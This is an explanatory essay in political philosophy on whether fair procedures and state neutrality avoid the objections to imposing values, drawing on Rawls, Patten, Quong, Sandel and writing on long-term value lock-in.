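# Whether fair and neutral procedures avoid the objections to imposing values

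## What is wrong with imposing values, and how is a fair procedure meant to help?

To impose values is to use power to make people live under values that they do not share or had no say in. A state does this to living people when it makes schoolchildren profess loyalty to a flag, and founders do it to future people when they write a constitution that later generations cannot amend. Philosophers usually ask whether a government may favour one religion, or one idea of a worthwhile life, over the others that its citizens hold. Writers on the long-term future ask the question on a larger scale, because they think people alive this century may be able to settle which values govern for a very long time.

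They call that prospect lock-in, meaning that one set of values or institutions persists for an extremely long time. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that the rulers of a locked-in society may be able to change course but never do so. Until now, death has limited what rulers could make permanent, since they could not determine what their successors would value. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do whatever human minds can do) could remove that limit, for instance by enforcing a constitution indefinitely.

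A common reply to worries about imposing values is to influence only how decisions are made. A procedure, such as an election, a jury trial or a coin toss, is a rule for reaching a decision that does not itself specify the decision. Someone who sets up a fair procedure and then stands back can claim to have imposed nothing. The strength of this reply depends on what is wrong with imposing values, and people object to it for at least four different reasons.

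### Error, disrespect, resistance and conflict

One objection to imposing values is that they may be wrong. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that every generation has had people confident that they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. Sometimes people recognize a mistake within a few years. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed schools to compel pupils to salute the flag, but it overruled that decision three years later in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Justices Black and Douglas, who had joined the earlier majority, explained that they still thought its principle sound but now believed they had misapplied it. The Court could correct the mistake because it was free to reverse itself. Lock-in would prevent such corrections, so the objection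 is stronger the longer an imposition lasts.

Disrespect is a separate objection, because a government can be right about what is good and still wrong the people it compels. West Virginia expelled children who refused to salute the flag, then treated their absence from school as unlawful. The children were Jehovah's Witnesses who refused on religious grounds, according to *Reconsidering Gobitis* (2008). Justice Robert Jackson's objection, written for the U.S. Supreme Court, holds whether or not patriotism is good. He wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion.

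Philosophers disagree about how widely the objection to imposing values applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes two readings of respect. On the first, which Martha Nussbaum defends, people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that a government that denigrates those doctrines treats the people who hold them as lesser citizens. On the second, respect is owed to people's capacity to reason, and people can revise their views, so a state that promotes a sound ideal and openly gives its reasons appeals to that capacity and insults nobody. A compulsory salute is disrespectful on both readings, because the state interferes with the child's creed without trying to persuade the child. The readings differ on milder measures, such as a subsidy for activities that officials consider valuable.

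People also resist having values imposed on them. After the First World War, several American states barred German from their schools, hoping to assimilate the children of immigrants. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, found that those children were less likely than others to volunteer in the Second World War, more likely to marry within their ethnic group, and more likely to give their own children decidedly German names. The policy strengthened the identity it was supposed to weaken. In slides on the same research, Fouka (2023) suggests that parents who oppose the policy put more effort into teaching their culture at home, and that the influence of peers amplifies the effect.

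Imposing values does not always provoke resistance, though. Fouka's slides list cases where language and school policies made culture more uniform, including nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, and cases from the early twentieth-century United States where they had no measurable effect. The objection that imposition provokes resistance also weakens as the power to impose grows. MacAskill describes a possible dictatorship that has no need to watch or control its citizens because it designed them to endorse their leader. Nobody there would resist, but the regime's values could still be wrong.

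The last complaint is about conflict, which can start before anyone has succeeded in imposing anything. If someone is going to impose values, each party would rather do it than suffer it, so rivals race to be first. Europe's wars of religion are the familiar example. In *Gobitis*, Justice Felix Frankfurter traced the American guarantee of religious freedom to centuries of strife over exclusive faiths, but still upheld the compulsory flag salute. Jackson drew the opposite lesson in *Barnette* (reproduced by the Supreme Court Historical Society), writing that as a government presses harder for unity, strife grows more bitter "as to whose unity it shall be". Lock-in gives everyone more reason to hurry, because on MacAskill's account the values of those who first gain power during the transition to artificial general intelligence could shape civilisation for its whole future.

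A procedure might answer some of these complaints but not others. Suppose two religious parties agree to draw lots over which faith the state will establish. If both keep the agreement, the race between them ends. But the draw is as likely to pick the worse creed as the better one, and the losers still live under a faith they reject. If a council of the country's wisest people chooses instead, it may well err less often than the lot, but everyone outside it has no say. Whether "procedure" avoids the objections to imposing values is therefore several questions, and their answers can differ.

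### When does a procedure make its result right?

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to its outcome. He called one of them perfect procedural justice and illustrated it with people who want to share a cake equally. If there are two people, one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter gets the piece the chooser leaves, and so does best by making the pieces equal. With more people, the cutter takes the last piece. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure is sure to produce it, provided that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

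A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has a standard independent of the procedure, which is that the court should convict if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no set of legal rules guarantees that result. A judge and jury can follow every rule carefully and still convict an innocent person. Better rules of evidence can only make correct verdicts more frequent.

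In a fair lottery, by contrast, there is no right winner whom the draw might fail to pick. If a hundred people each hold one ticket with the same one-in-a-hundred chance, whoever wins has won fairly because the draw was fair. This is pure procedural justice, which Rawls illustrates in *A Theory of Justice* with a series of bets that people enter freely, with an expected gain of zero and no cheating. Whatever distribution of money results is fair, "or at least not unfair".

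So the procedure itself makes the result right only in the pure case. The *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), describes the contrast as one of direction. The outcome of a lottery is just because of the procedure, whereas a procedure for dividing a cake or conducting a trial is just because of the outcomes it produces.

Rawls attached two conditions to the pure case. First, people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone does not justify a given distribution. Second, the background must be fair. When Rawls applied the idea to a whole society's distribution of income and wealth, the background included a just constitution and just economic and social institutions. A society therefore needs a good deal of substantive justice before the procedure can make its distribution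 just.

The error complaint, that imposed values may be wrong, makes sense only if some values are better than others regardless of how people arrive at them. Anyone who makes it must therefore see a procedure for choosing values as something like a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict. The procedure's defenders then have to show that it tends towards the right answer, and its fairness alone doesn't show that. Someone who denies that any such standard exists can treat the procedure as a lottery. The result then can't be mistaken, and the remaining questions are whether the procedure is fair and who decided that it was. Rawls noted a similar division among theorists of justice. Utilitarians already have an independent standard, because they judge institutions by the total satisfaction they produce. For them, the institutions that Rawls hoped to treat as a pure procedure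 are an imperfect one.

### Three proposals for steering only the process

Fair deliberation is the proposal to settle disputed values through open discussion among equals, usually with a vote at the end. *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (Cohen 1994) describes democracy in this way, as an institution for giving reasons, one to which every adult has fair access. Cohen adds that people who accept such a process cannot consistently argue within it that some citizens' interests count for less. He was arguing against the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who held a more minimal view. Hampshire thought that people with opposed moralities will never agree on what a just outcome is, but that they can agree to hear one another out. He considered it reasonable for each side to insist on a hearing but fanatical to insist on winning. Deliberation at least partly addresses all four complaints. Argument may expose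 mistakes, a hearing is a form of respect, and a side that expects another hearing next year has less reason to revolt or to strike first.

Liberal neutrality holds that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another. A conception of the good is a person's or community's view of what makes a life worth living, such as prayer, scholarship or comfort among friends. Richard Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, notes that defenders of neutrality see it as a general form of religious tolerance, in which the state treats disputes about the good life as it already treats disputes between churches. Sandel (1997) rejects neutrality in *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic*, but he describes its motive fairly when he writes that it "worries about the danger of imposing on people values they may not share". The proposed remedy is a framework of rights within which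 citizens pursue their own ends so long as they let others do the same. By the time Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* appeared in 2012, many liberal philosophers had given up the idea, and some of the dispute is about what "neutral" means.

The newest proposal is to keep the future open. Its advocates, including MacAskill, want the present generation to avoid choosing a final form of society and instead put later people in a position to choose well, through a long period of collective reflection or some other route. MacAskill compares this generation to a teenager who doesn't know what career to follow but knows that an education will keep options open. The proposal mainly addresses the risk of error. It would leave many possible futures available, encourage people to examine their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill also wants these arrangements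 to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so some parts of the open future would be fixed.

### The case against the reply

Critics can make two objections to all three proposals. The first is that every procedure embeds substantive values, so whoever picks the procedure has already picked some of the values. The second is that people can contest any procedure by refusing to accept it as fair, or capture it by gaining control and using it for their own group's ends while its outward form survives.

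Cohen's best-known example in the 1994 paper supports the first part. In it, a country's citizens belong to several faiths and agree on democratic procedures but on nothing deeper. A majority passes a constitutional amendment that requires everyone to worship on Sunday. Everyone can still vote, speak and campaign for repeal, so by purely procedural tests nothing has gone wrong. But some citizens believe that God commands them to worship on another day, and Cohen asks how they could have consented to a process that might realistically end this way. The country could repair the process, for instance by requiring a larger majority on religious questions. But if the reason for the repair is that it better protects people's worship, then the judgement about which procedure is fair depends on a substantive judgement about how much worship matters.

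Hampshire would answer that outcomes are by nature open to dispute and "processes need not be". Cohen replies that Hampshire never explains what makes a process fair. If unconstrained majority rule counts as fair, a fair process could approve slavery if enough voters favored it, yet Hampshire regards slavery as unjust everywhere and always. To rule out such results, Hampshire needs a more substantive idea of fairness, which would give people more to reject.

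The example does not show that every procedure is an imposition. Cohen's fairly hopeful conclusion is that if people with different moralities can agree on a democratic procedure, they can also agree on the substantive values that come with it. A pessimist can accept the same premise and conclude that they will agree on neither. So critics who find a value inside a procedure still have to show that some of the people living under the procedure reject that value.

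The gambling in Rawls's example is fair only if no one cheats. The second part of the counter-thesis, about capture, concerns what happens when someone does. Cohen touches on a case close to capture, in which a ban on certain political opinions applies to everyone equally and leaves everyone's vote intact, yet effectively disenfranchises the people who hold those opinions. Finding out whether such things happen often, and whether safeguards stop them, requires historical and experimental evidence, not philosophical analysis of the word "fair".

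Either part can hold without the other. A rigged lottery takes no side about how to live, but whoever rigged it has captured it. MacAskill's machine-enforced constitution might resist capture for a million years while holding everyone to the values of the people who drafted it. Evidence for one part is therefore not evidence for the other. Fixing a problem with one can also make the other worse, because a procedure that is harder to overturn binds people more firmly to values they never accepted.

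## What would it mean for an institution to be neutral?

When people disagree about whether a school system or a constitution is neutral, they are often looking at different parts of it. One person looks at what the founders were trying to do, another at who gained. Patten sorts out these disagreements with a simple model of policy-making, in which a state has intentions (I), acts on them by adopting a policy (P), and can foresee some of the policy's effects (E). A test of neutrality can apply to any of the three. Because an intention includes both a goal and the reason for pursuing it, the model yields four tests:

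- Neutrality of aim forbids the state to adopt a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification forbids policies whose fundamental reason includes a judgement about how valuable a particular conception of the good is.
- Neutrality of effect forbids policies that make one conception more or less successful, relative to some baseline, unless the state does as much for or against its rivals.
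- Neutrality of treatment requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions, even if some then do better than others.

### Testing intentions

An institution's aim and its justification are usually either both neutral or both not, but one can be neutral without the other. Suppose a government promotes a temperance movement because sober workers have fewer accidents. Its aim isn't neutral, because it is trying to win converts, but its justification is, because its reason is safety at work and not the worth of a sober life. Another government might tax gambling heavily because it considers gambling worthless, while hoping that gamblers will carry on and keep paying. Its justification isn't neutral, even though it isn't trying to reduce gambling.

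Patten objects to both tests with a case that passes them but shouldn't. Legislators who don't know whether a religion is true make it the official one. Most citizens belong to its church, and the legislators expect the state to have more authority if people associate it with that church. The plan doesn't require the church to gain members, and nobody has judged its teachings. The aim and the justification are therefore both neutral, but a state with an official church is the standard example of a state that isn't neutral.

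A defender of the justification test could make it stricter. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, divides it into two requirements. The reasons for a policy must be strong enough without relying on controversial claims about the good, and all reasonable members of society must be able to appreciate their force. Lowry applies this to an example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, in which a state fosters a national culture so that citizens feel enough solidarity to support egalitarian policies. Unless the state spends a prohibitive amount, the culture it fosters will favour the dominant group. Nobody has claimed that the dominant culture is better, so the policy meets the first requirement. But it disadvantages minorities, and Lowry, following Michael Pendlebury, argues that they can reasonably find the case for the policy weaker as a result. The state therefore also owes them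 a suitable set of minority rights.

The same reasoning would probably rule out Patten's official church, since citizens of other faiths could object to their position under it. But that objection is about how the policy affects people, so a test that was supposed to depend only on reasons now depends partly on results.

Intentions are also hard to establish. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. Intent is even harder to discern for a constitution, whose many drafters may have voted for the same clause for different reasons.

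### Why Rawls gave up neutrality of effect

The official church violates neutrality of effect because it can be expected to gain at its rivals' expense. Patten distinguishes two kinds of success that a policy might affect. A conception of the good can gain adherents, or it can become easier for its existing adherents to live by. The philosopher Joseph Raz, who rejected neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), made a similar distinction. According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz's critic Wojciech Sadurski thought a state could realistically be neutral about people's chances of living by the ideals they already have, but not about which ideals they will adopt.

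But almost every policy fails this test. If the law protects people's freedom to change how they live, dull and unpopular ways of life lose members they would have kept under a more coercive state. If the state distributes resources fairly, people with expensive tastes find it harder to satisfy them. Patten notes that liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for such effects, which suggests that they never accepted a general duty to equalize results.

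Rawls also held that neutrality of effect is impossible and that trying to counteract the influence of institutions is futile, as Dai and Xiao (2025) recount in *Embracing Contradiction*. They give the example of education. Schools inevitably affect the social climate, and some doctrines do better in that climate than others. To cancel this influence, a government would need to know how many followers each doctrine would have had without it. The government could not learn this from a society with no public schools, because parents, churches and employers would be shaping children instead.

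Rawls kept a version of neutrality of aim, in which the state ensures that all citizens have an equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good (Lehning, 1990, *Liberalism and Capabilities*). Conceptions that conflict with Rawls's principles of justice are not permissible, so a sect that wants to punish heretics has no claim to an equal chance of doing so.

A promise that a process will leave all values equally well placed resembles a demanding standard that Lehning quotes from Raz, on which a state is neutral only if people can choose any conception of the good "with an equal prospect of realizing it". If Rawls is right, nobody can keep that promise. A long period of open debate, for example, would tend to help values whose supporters like arguing and hurt values that people hold out of habit or obedience. Even if the organizers didn't intend this effect and gave everyone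 the same right to speak, they couldn't truthfully tell the losers that the process had nothing to do with the result.

Effects may still matter, even if no state can equalize them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, and Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. An example from Alan Montefiore, which Raz took up and Iwasa retells, shows why someone might hesitate to set effects aside. Two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz used the case to show that acting neutrally and acting fairly differ, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral.

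### Patten's alternative: neutrality of treatment

Patten himself proposes that the state equalize what it puts in rather than what comes out. He compares the state to a philanthropist with two worthy projects to fund. The philanthropist could give each project whatever sum would bring them closest to equal success, or could give them equal sums. The philanthropist can give equal sums without knowing how either project will turn out.

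If the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%, it treats the two unequally, even if it didn't intend to favour either and neither loses any followers. Equal treatment can also produce very unequal results. Patten imagines a local authority that opens a public field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers don't have enough players for a team. Patten thinks most people would agree that the authority has not taken sides.

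According to Patten, a state can treat conceptions of the good equally in at least three ways. It can stay uninvolved and apply general rules, as when it separates church and state. It can provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service that protects synagogues and every other building. Or it can give different groups comparable but different things, such as a skating rink and squash courts for residents who have no use for its skateboard park.

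This test handles the case of the official church better than the tests of intention do, without making nearly every law count as non-neutral. But it needs a measure of inputs that is independent of results. Patten concedes this, and that his test "stands or falls" with the view that justice concerns people's shares of resources and not how well their lives go. He defends it as a requirement of fairness that sometimes gives way to other considerations, and he doesn't claim that the values behind it are neutral. The father in Montefiore's example would pass the test, but the weaker child would still have a complaint.

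### Two faiths and one budget

What counts as neutral depends heavily on the measure chosen. Suppose a town has 10,000 to spend on places of worship. Faith A has 900 members, faith B has 100, and a hall costs 1,500. The town could give each faith 10 per member, give both the same sum, or build one hall for each and keep the remaining 7,000.

| Scheme | A receives | B receives | Per member of A | Per member of B | Halls A can build | Halls B can build |
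|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sum per person | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Same sum per faith | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.56 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| One hall per faith | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.67 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

If the town pays each faith per person, B's grant is 500 short of a hall, while A can afford six halls. Members of B can say that the town has funded the majority's worship and not theirs. If the town gives each faith an equal grant, members of A can say that it values a neighbour's religion nine times as highly as their own. A's complaint is accurate if the baseline is equal money per person, and B's is accurate if the baseline is an equal ability to worship together.

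The tests of intention can't settle the dispute. Under any of the schemes, the town may aim to let residents gather for worship, and neither "every resident counts equally" nor "every faith counts equally" involves judging which faith is better. Neutrality of treatment doesn't settle it either. A payment per person works much like a voucher, which Patten describes as a generic benefit, while a hall for each faith resembles the rink and the squash courts. Patten allows that the tests of intention or effect might help a state choose between such strategies.

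He might tell B's members what he would tell the cricketers, that having unpopular tastes gives people no grounds for complaint if they are treated equally. But he also thinks the state has a weightier reason to be neutral about religion than about sport, so he can't give B's members that answer as easily.

Another problem with equal grants is that someone must decide what counts as one faith. If A splits into two denominations, the town divides the money among three groups, giving each 3,333. A's members together then receive 6,667 instead of 5,000, although nobody has joined or left. To prevent this, officials would have to decide which religious differences make groups separate faiths.

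The town can't avoid this dispute by spending nothing, either. Each member of B would then have to pay 15 for a hall, while each member of A would have to pay only 1.67. The same dispute would arise over whether that difference is a bias or just a consequence of B's size.

### Neutrality by degrees

One response is to stop treating neutrality as all or nothing. Raz, quoted by Fisher and colleagues, wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". That seems right in some cases. The town would be less neutral if it gave the whole 10,000 to A than if it paid 10 a head, whether the baseline is equal money per person or per faith.

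In other cases the ranking depends on the baseline. If the baseline is equal money per person, giving everything to A misallocates only 1,000, while splitting the budget equally between the faiths misallocates 4,000. By that measure, a town that gives B nothing is closer to neutral than a town that gives both faiths the same amount. If the baseline is equal money per faith, the town that splits the budget equally is closer to neutral.

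Iwasa quotes Raz's general argument that there are always different baselines that lead to conflicting judgements, and no rational grounds for preferring one. A related example concerns Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay would hinder the country with the shortage by doing nothing. But as neutrality is ordinarily understood, Uruguay would break it by starting to supply that country after the fighting began. Sadurski proposes using the warring parties' rational expectations about outside help as the baseline. Iwasa replies that rational parties who start from different assumptions will expect different things.

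Iwasa takes Raz to mean that a state can't even approximate neutrality, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about degrees. Perhaps the two are consistent if a degree of neutrality always means distance from a stated baseline. A state can then be more or less neutral relative to a given baseline without having an overall degree of neutrality.

Even with an agreed scale, there is more than one way to compare distances. Iwasa imagines three people who want a good in amounts of –4, 1 and 6. No amount is equally far from all three. At 1, the distances are 5, 0 and 5. Iwasa observes that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are more nearly equal in proportion, but the largest difference between them would double from 5 to 10.

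A sensible measure should therefore reward satisfying people as well as treating them alike. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a measure for AI systems that answer political questions. They discard any answer that could win more approval from one side without losing any from the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They tested the measure on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants. Answers that gave a short paragraph to each side had an average gap of less than 5%, and they lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers written entirely from the participant's own side.

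That is encouraging evidence that opponents can accept the same description of their dispute. Accepting the same decision is harder, because even a town that fully describes what both faiths want can't spend the same money twice. The measure also still requires a choice of baseline. Stray and colleagues give each side equal weight, but note that one might prefer approval in proportion to each side's numbers. The town makes the same choice when it decides whether to pay per faith or per person. Surveys are also limited to people who are alive now.

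*Neutrality, Political* argues that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values that justify neutrality. The same holds for the town's choice of a baseline for measuring degrees of neutrality, and the four complaints about imposing values support different choices. Someone worried about disrespect has reason to look at what the town offers each person and why. Someone worried about error has more reason to care whether the smaller faith can keep a hall open, in case it turns out to be right. If the worry is resistance or conflict, the relevant baseline may be whatever each side expects to get by refusing to cooperate, which could favour the 900 because they are stronger.

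## Can neutrality be justified without a contested value?

If the choice of baseline depends on the values behind neutrality, its defenders need to say what those values are. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, explains that this is awkward because governments usually justify a policy by naming a good it promotes, but a state that stays neutral for the sake of some value is not neutral about that value. For example, a state might refuse to favour any church because people should choose their faith for themselves. A citizen who believes that God has already settled the matter can ask why the state acts on that opinion. The defender can then cite a further value, which someone else may reject, or insist that the original value is correct.

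Most defenders try to stop this regress by separating people's ideals of life, on which the state is neutral, from some other value that explains why it should be neutral. This would answer the objection to imposing values if everyone living under the state accepted the explanation. Philosophers have tried at least four explanations: autonomy, equal respect, peace, and doubt about who is right.

### Four grounds for neutrality, and who rejects them

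John Stuart Mill relied on autonomy to justify neutrality. As Rudisill reads him, Mill thought that happiness is the supreme good and that people achieve it by directing their own lives. On this reading, the state should be neutral among the many ways they can do so. Mill knew that some people rejected the premise, and in *On Liberty* he described a "Calvinistic theory" according to which self-will is humanity's one great offence and obedience is its whole good. Someone who believes this has no reason to want a state that protects self-direction.

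Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of Rawls's later views, also thinks autonomy is the wrong basis for neutrality. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he told Marshall that a liberalism built on an ideal of the autonomous life is in one way no different from a politics that uses state power to promote Catholicism or Islam. And people who value autonomy may not want neutrality. Raz thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good things, so he concluded that the state should subsidize good options and discourage bad ones.

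Equal respect may seem harder to reject as a basis for neutrality. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, describes Rawls's original argument that basing people's rights on one conception of the good imposes some people's values on others, and so fails to respect everyone's capacity to choose their own ends. Quong adds that the state can show disrespect without coercing anyone. He asks why it would need to subsidize worthwhile activities when citizens already have fair shares of rights and resources, unless it expects them to choose badly when left alone.

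People have rejected equal respect in practice as well as in theory. In the *Dred Scott* case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that African Americans were not citizens, and neo-Nazis still march in support of the view that some citizens lack equal standing. Perfectionists, who think the state may promote ways of life because they are good, can accept equal respect but deny that it requires neutrality, provided that the state openly gives its reasons.

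One advantage of justifying neutrality by peace is that people who despise each other can both want peace. Sandel tests this justification against the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas argued that Americans would never agree about slavery, so the federal government should take no position and let each territory decide, or the country would risk civil war. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to whether people voted for it. Anyone who considers a wrong grave enough can likewise reject peace as a reason for neutrality. A state that is neutral for the sake of peace also has little reason to accommodate people who are too weak to disturb it. Douglas, for example, offered his bargain to voters, who did not include the enslaved people whose lives it concerned.

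The remaining justification for neutrality is doubt about which religion or way of life is best. If nobody can be sure, perhaps no government should act as though it knew. But many believers are sure, and Rawls repeatedly denied that his theory depended on scepticism about their beliefs. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, describes two attempts to use a milder form of doubt. R. J. Leland and Han van Wietmarschen ask citizens to accept that even the most competent reasoners disagree about religious and ethical doctrines. Fabienne Peter argues that people often can't retrieve or share all the evidence that shaped their beliefs, so two people can reasonably hold opposite views.

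Edenberg also reports David Enoch's general objection that if such considerations are strong enough to stop people from relying on their religion in politics, they seem strong enough to undermine belief in the religion. If they are too weak to do that, it is unclear why people shouldn't rely on it. People also disagree about neutrality as persistently as they do about many ideals of life. A government that should not act on disputed beliefs about the good would seem to have the same reason not to act on a disputed belief in neutrality.

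### The original position and Nagel's objection

Rawls's best-known argument appears to avoid choosing among these grounds. In what he called the original position, imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own race, class, sex, religion or aims, though they know general facts from the social and natural sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they work from a list of the major conceptions of justice and pick the one that would best enable them to pursue whatever ends they turn out to have. Rawls thought they would choose two principles, the first of which guarantees equal basic liberties, including freedom of conscience. For example, people who might turn out to belong to the country's smallest sect have good reason to refuse an official church.

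The choice seems neutral because nobody making it knows which conception of the good it will help, but this means they need some other basis for choosing. Rawls supplied one by assuming that they want more of certain "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunity and income, which he considered useful for almost any plan of life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that the original position is therefore not neutral. In a passage Patten quotes, Nagel wrote that the original position seems to presuppose an individualistic conception of the good, on which the best thing a person can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path" without interfering with other people's rights.

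Suppose two people have equal liberties and incomes. One wants to climb mountains, and the other wants to live in a village where everyone keeps the same Sabbath. The climber can use money and liberty directly, but the villager's way of life depends on the neighbours, who may use the same liberty to stop keeping the Sabbath. A defender of Rawls can answer that the villager is free to look for like-minded neighbours, and that a village with the power to hold its members could trap a would-be climber. That may be a good reason to put liberty first, but it assumes that the freedom to leave matters more than the survival of a shared way of life, which the villager may dispute.

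So the original position still relies on the contested value, which Rawls built into his description of the people who choose. He defended that description in *A Theory of Justice* by arguing that people's capacity to choose their ends is more fundamental to them than the ends they choose. Sandel and other communitarians rejected this account of the self.

### Rawls's appeal to reasonable citizens

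In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls no longer wanted to depend on that account. He now thought that free societies will always contain people with incompatible religions and philosophies, because people who use their reason freely reach different conclusions. He therefore looked for principles that they could accept without first agreeing about human nature or the purpose of life. He called the result a political conception of justice, in which people are regarded as free and independent only in their role as citizens. A monk may find it unthinkable to question his vows, but he would keep the same rights as a citizen if he left his order.

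Rawls hoped that this conception would win an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. A utilitarian might support fair cooperation because it makes people happier, and a religious believer because God commands it. Rawls distinguished this from a truce between hostile groups, which either side may break once it is strong enough to win. Members of an overlapping consensus have their own moral reasons to keep cooperating.

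He didn't expect everyone to join, and required only that the principles be acceptable to reasonable citizens. On Quong's definition, reasonable people accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about the good life. Mill's Calvinist is unreasonable by this definition, because he blames the disagreement on other people's corruption.

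This limit makes the answer look circular. Rawls's principles are supposed to be legitimate because all reasonable citizens can accept them, but citizens count as reasonable only if they already accept the ideas behind the principles. The definition guarantees their agreement, so the agreement can't show that the ideas are uncontested. Someone could use the same method to "prove" that all reasonable people accept an official church, by calling everyone who objects unreasonable. Billingham raises a more serious objection of this kind in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, arguing that perfectionists can build a theory with the same structure as Quong's and address it to a different group of people.

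How much the circularity matters depends on the argument's purpose. Rudisill reports that it did not trouble Rawls, who intended his theory for modern constitutional democracies and thought their history already ruled out some conceptions of the good. Quong is more explicit. He told Marshall that he isn't trying to justify liberalism to people who reject its basic ideas, which he compared to justifying morality by appealing to self-interest. He asks which laws would be legitimate among people who already accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation, and it isn't circular to work out what follows from those premises.

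Quong's project can't show that neutrality avoids imposing values, because it doesn't require the agreement of the people most likely to complain. Quong thinks these people should have the same rights as everyone else, though he also thinks nobody has a protected right to attack other citizens' equal standing. Those rights protect them considerably, but they still have to live under principles they reject, and on his account nobody owes them a justification they could accept.

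Rudisill argues that Mill's approach treats people like the Calvinist better. Millian officials would tell him that autonomy really is good, and he could try to prove them wrong. Rawlsian officials would tell him only that the majority shares certain political values, which makes his arguments about whether those values are true irrelevant. This is a little unfair to Rawls, who, as Sandel notes, did not defend his principles just by saying that they are widely shared. But Rawls did ask citizens to keep their religious convictions out of public debates about basic justice, so in those debates the Calvinist could not make the argument that matters most to him.

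### Is disagreement about justice any different?

Sandel's further objection applies even if everyone is reasonable. Rawls wanted the state to be neutral about the good life because free people who reason well disagree about it. But such people also disagree about questions of justice, such as taxation, immigration, capital punishment and free speech, and Rawls did not want the state to be neutral about justice. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection.

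Sandel considers the reply that people who disagree about justice are only applying shared principles differently, as when two people who believe in free speech disagree about whether it covers advertising. He answers that some disputes are about the principles themselves. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they improve the condition of the least advantaged, whereas libertarians hold that the state has no right to redistribute income at all. Sandel thinks Rawls has the better arguments and that the state may act on them despite the libertarians' dissent. He then asks why good arguments couldn't also entitle the state to act on a disputed view of the good. On gay rights, for example, he would let citizens argue that gay relationships can express the same love and responsibility as heterosexual ones. Rawls's limits on public debate would allow them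 to argue only that the law should not judge those relationships.

A neutralist could accept the symmetry and forbid the state to act on either kind of dispute. Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, attribute this position to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who allows state action only where all reasonable people agree. Quong thinks this would leave the state with no usable principles of justice. Everyone may agree that people should get their fair share, but they will disagree about how large the shares should be.

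Quong replies to the asymmetry objection by distinguishing foundational disagreements, in which people share no premises that could settle who is right, from justificatory disagreements, in which they share a standard for judging arguments but reach different conclusions. His example of a foundational disagreement is a dispute about recreational drugs. Mike argues from the word of God, which carries no weight with Sara, an atheist who thinks that only harm to other people can make an action wrong.

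In Quong's example of a justificatory disagreement, Sara and Tony differ over whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Sara cites equality of opportunity, and Tony cites religious freedom. If Tony wins the vote, Sara has lost to an argument based on a value she also holds. Quong claims reasonable people's disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because he defines reasonable people as sharing an ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. Their disagreements about the good life are often foundational.

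Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much people must share for a disagreement to be justificatory. If they only need to share basic values such as freedom and equality, some will still lose to considerations they reject. Suppose Alice wants a law to protect privacy at work, and Rob, who shares those basic values, denies that privacy at work has any value. If Alice wins, Rob loses to a consideration he rejects, much as Sara would lose to Mike. If people must instead share every value that either side cites, that would explain why the losers should accept the result. But many ordinary disputes about justice would no longer qualify, and Quong would have to call many of the participants unreasonable.

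Agreement on the values doesn't help much either if people still disagree about their weight. Fowler and Stemplowska suspect that most people on both sides of the abortion debate see some value in the life of the fetus and some in a woman's control over her body. The two sides disagree about how to weigh these values, and their weightings may matter as much to them as any religious doctrine.

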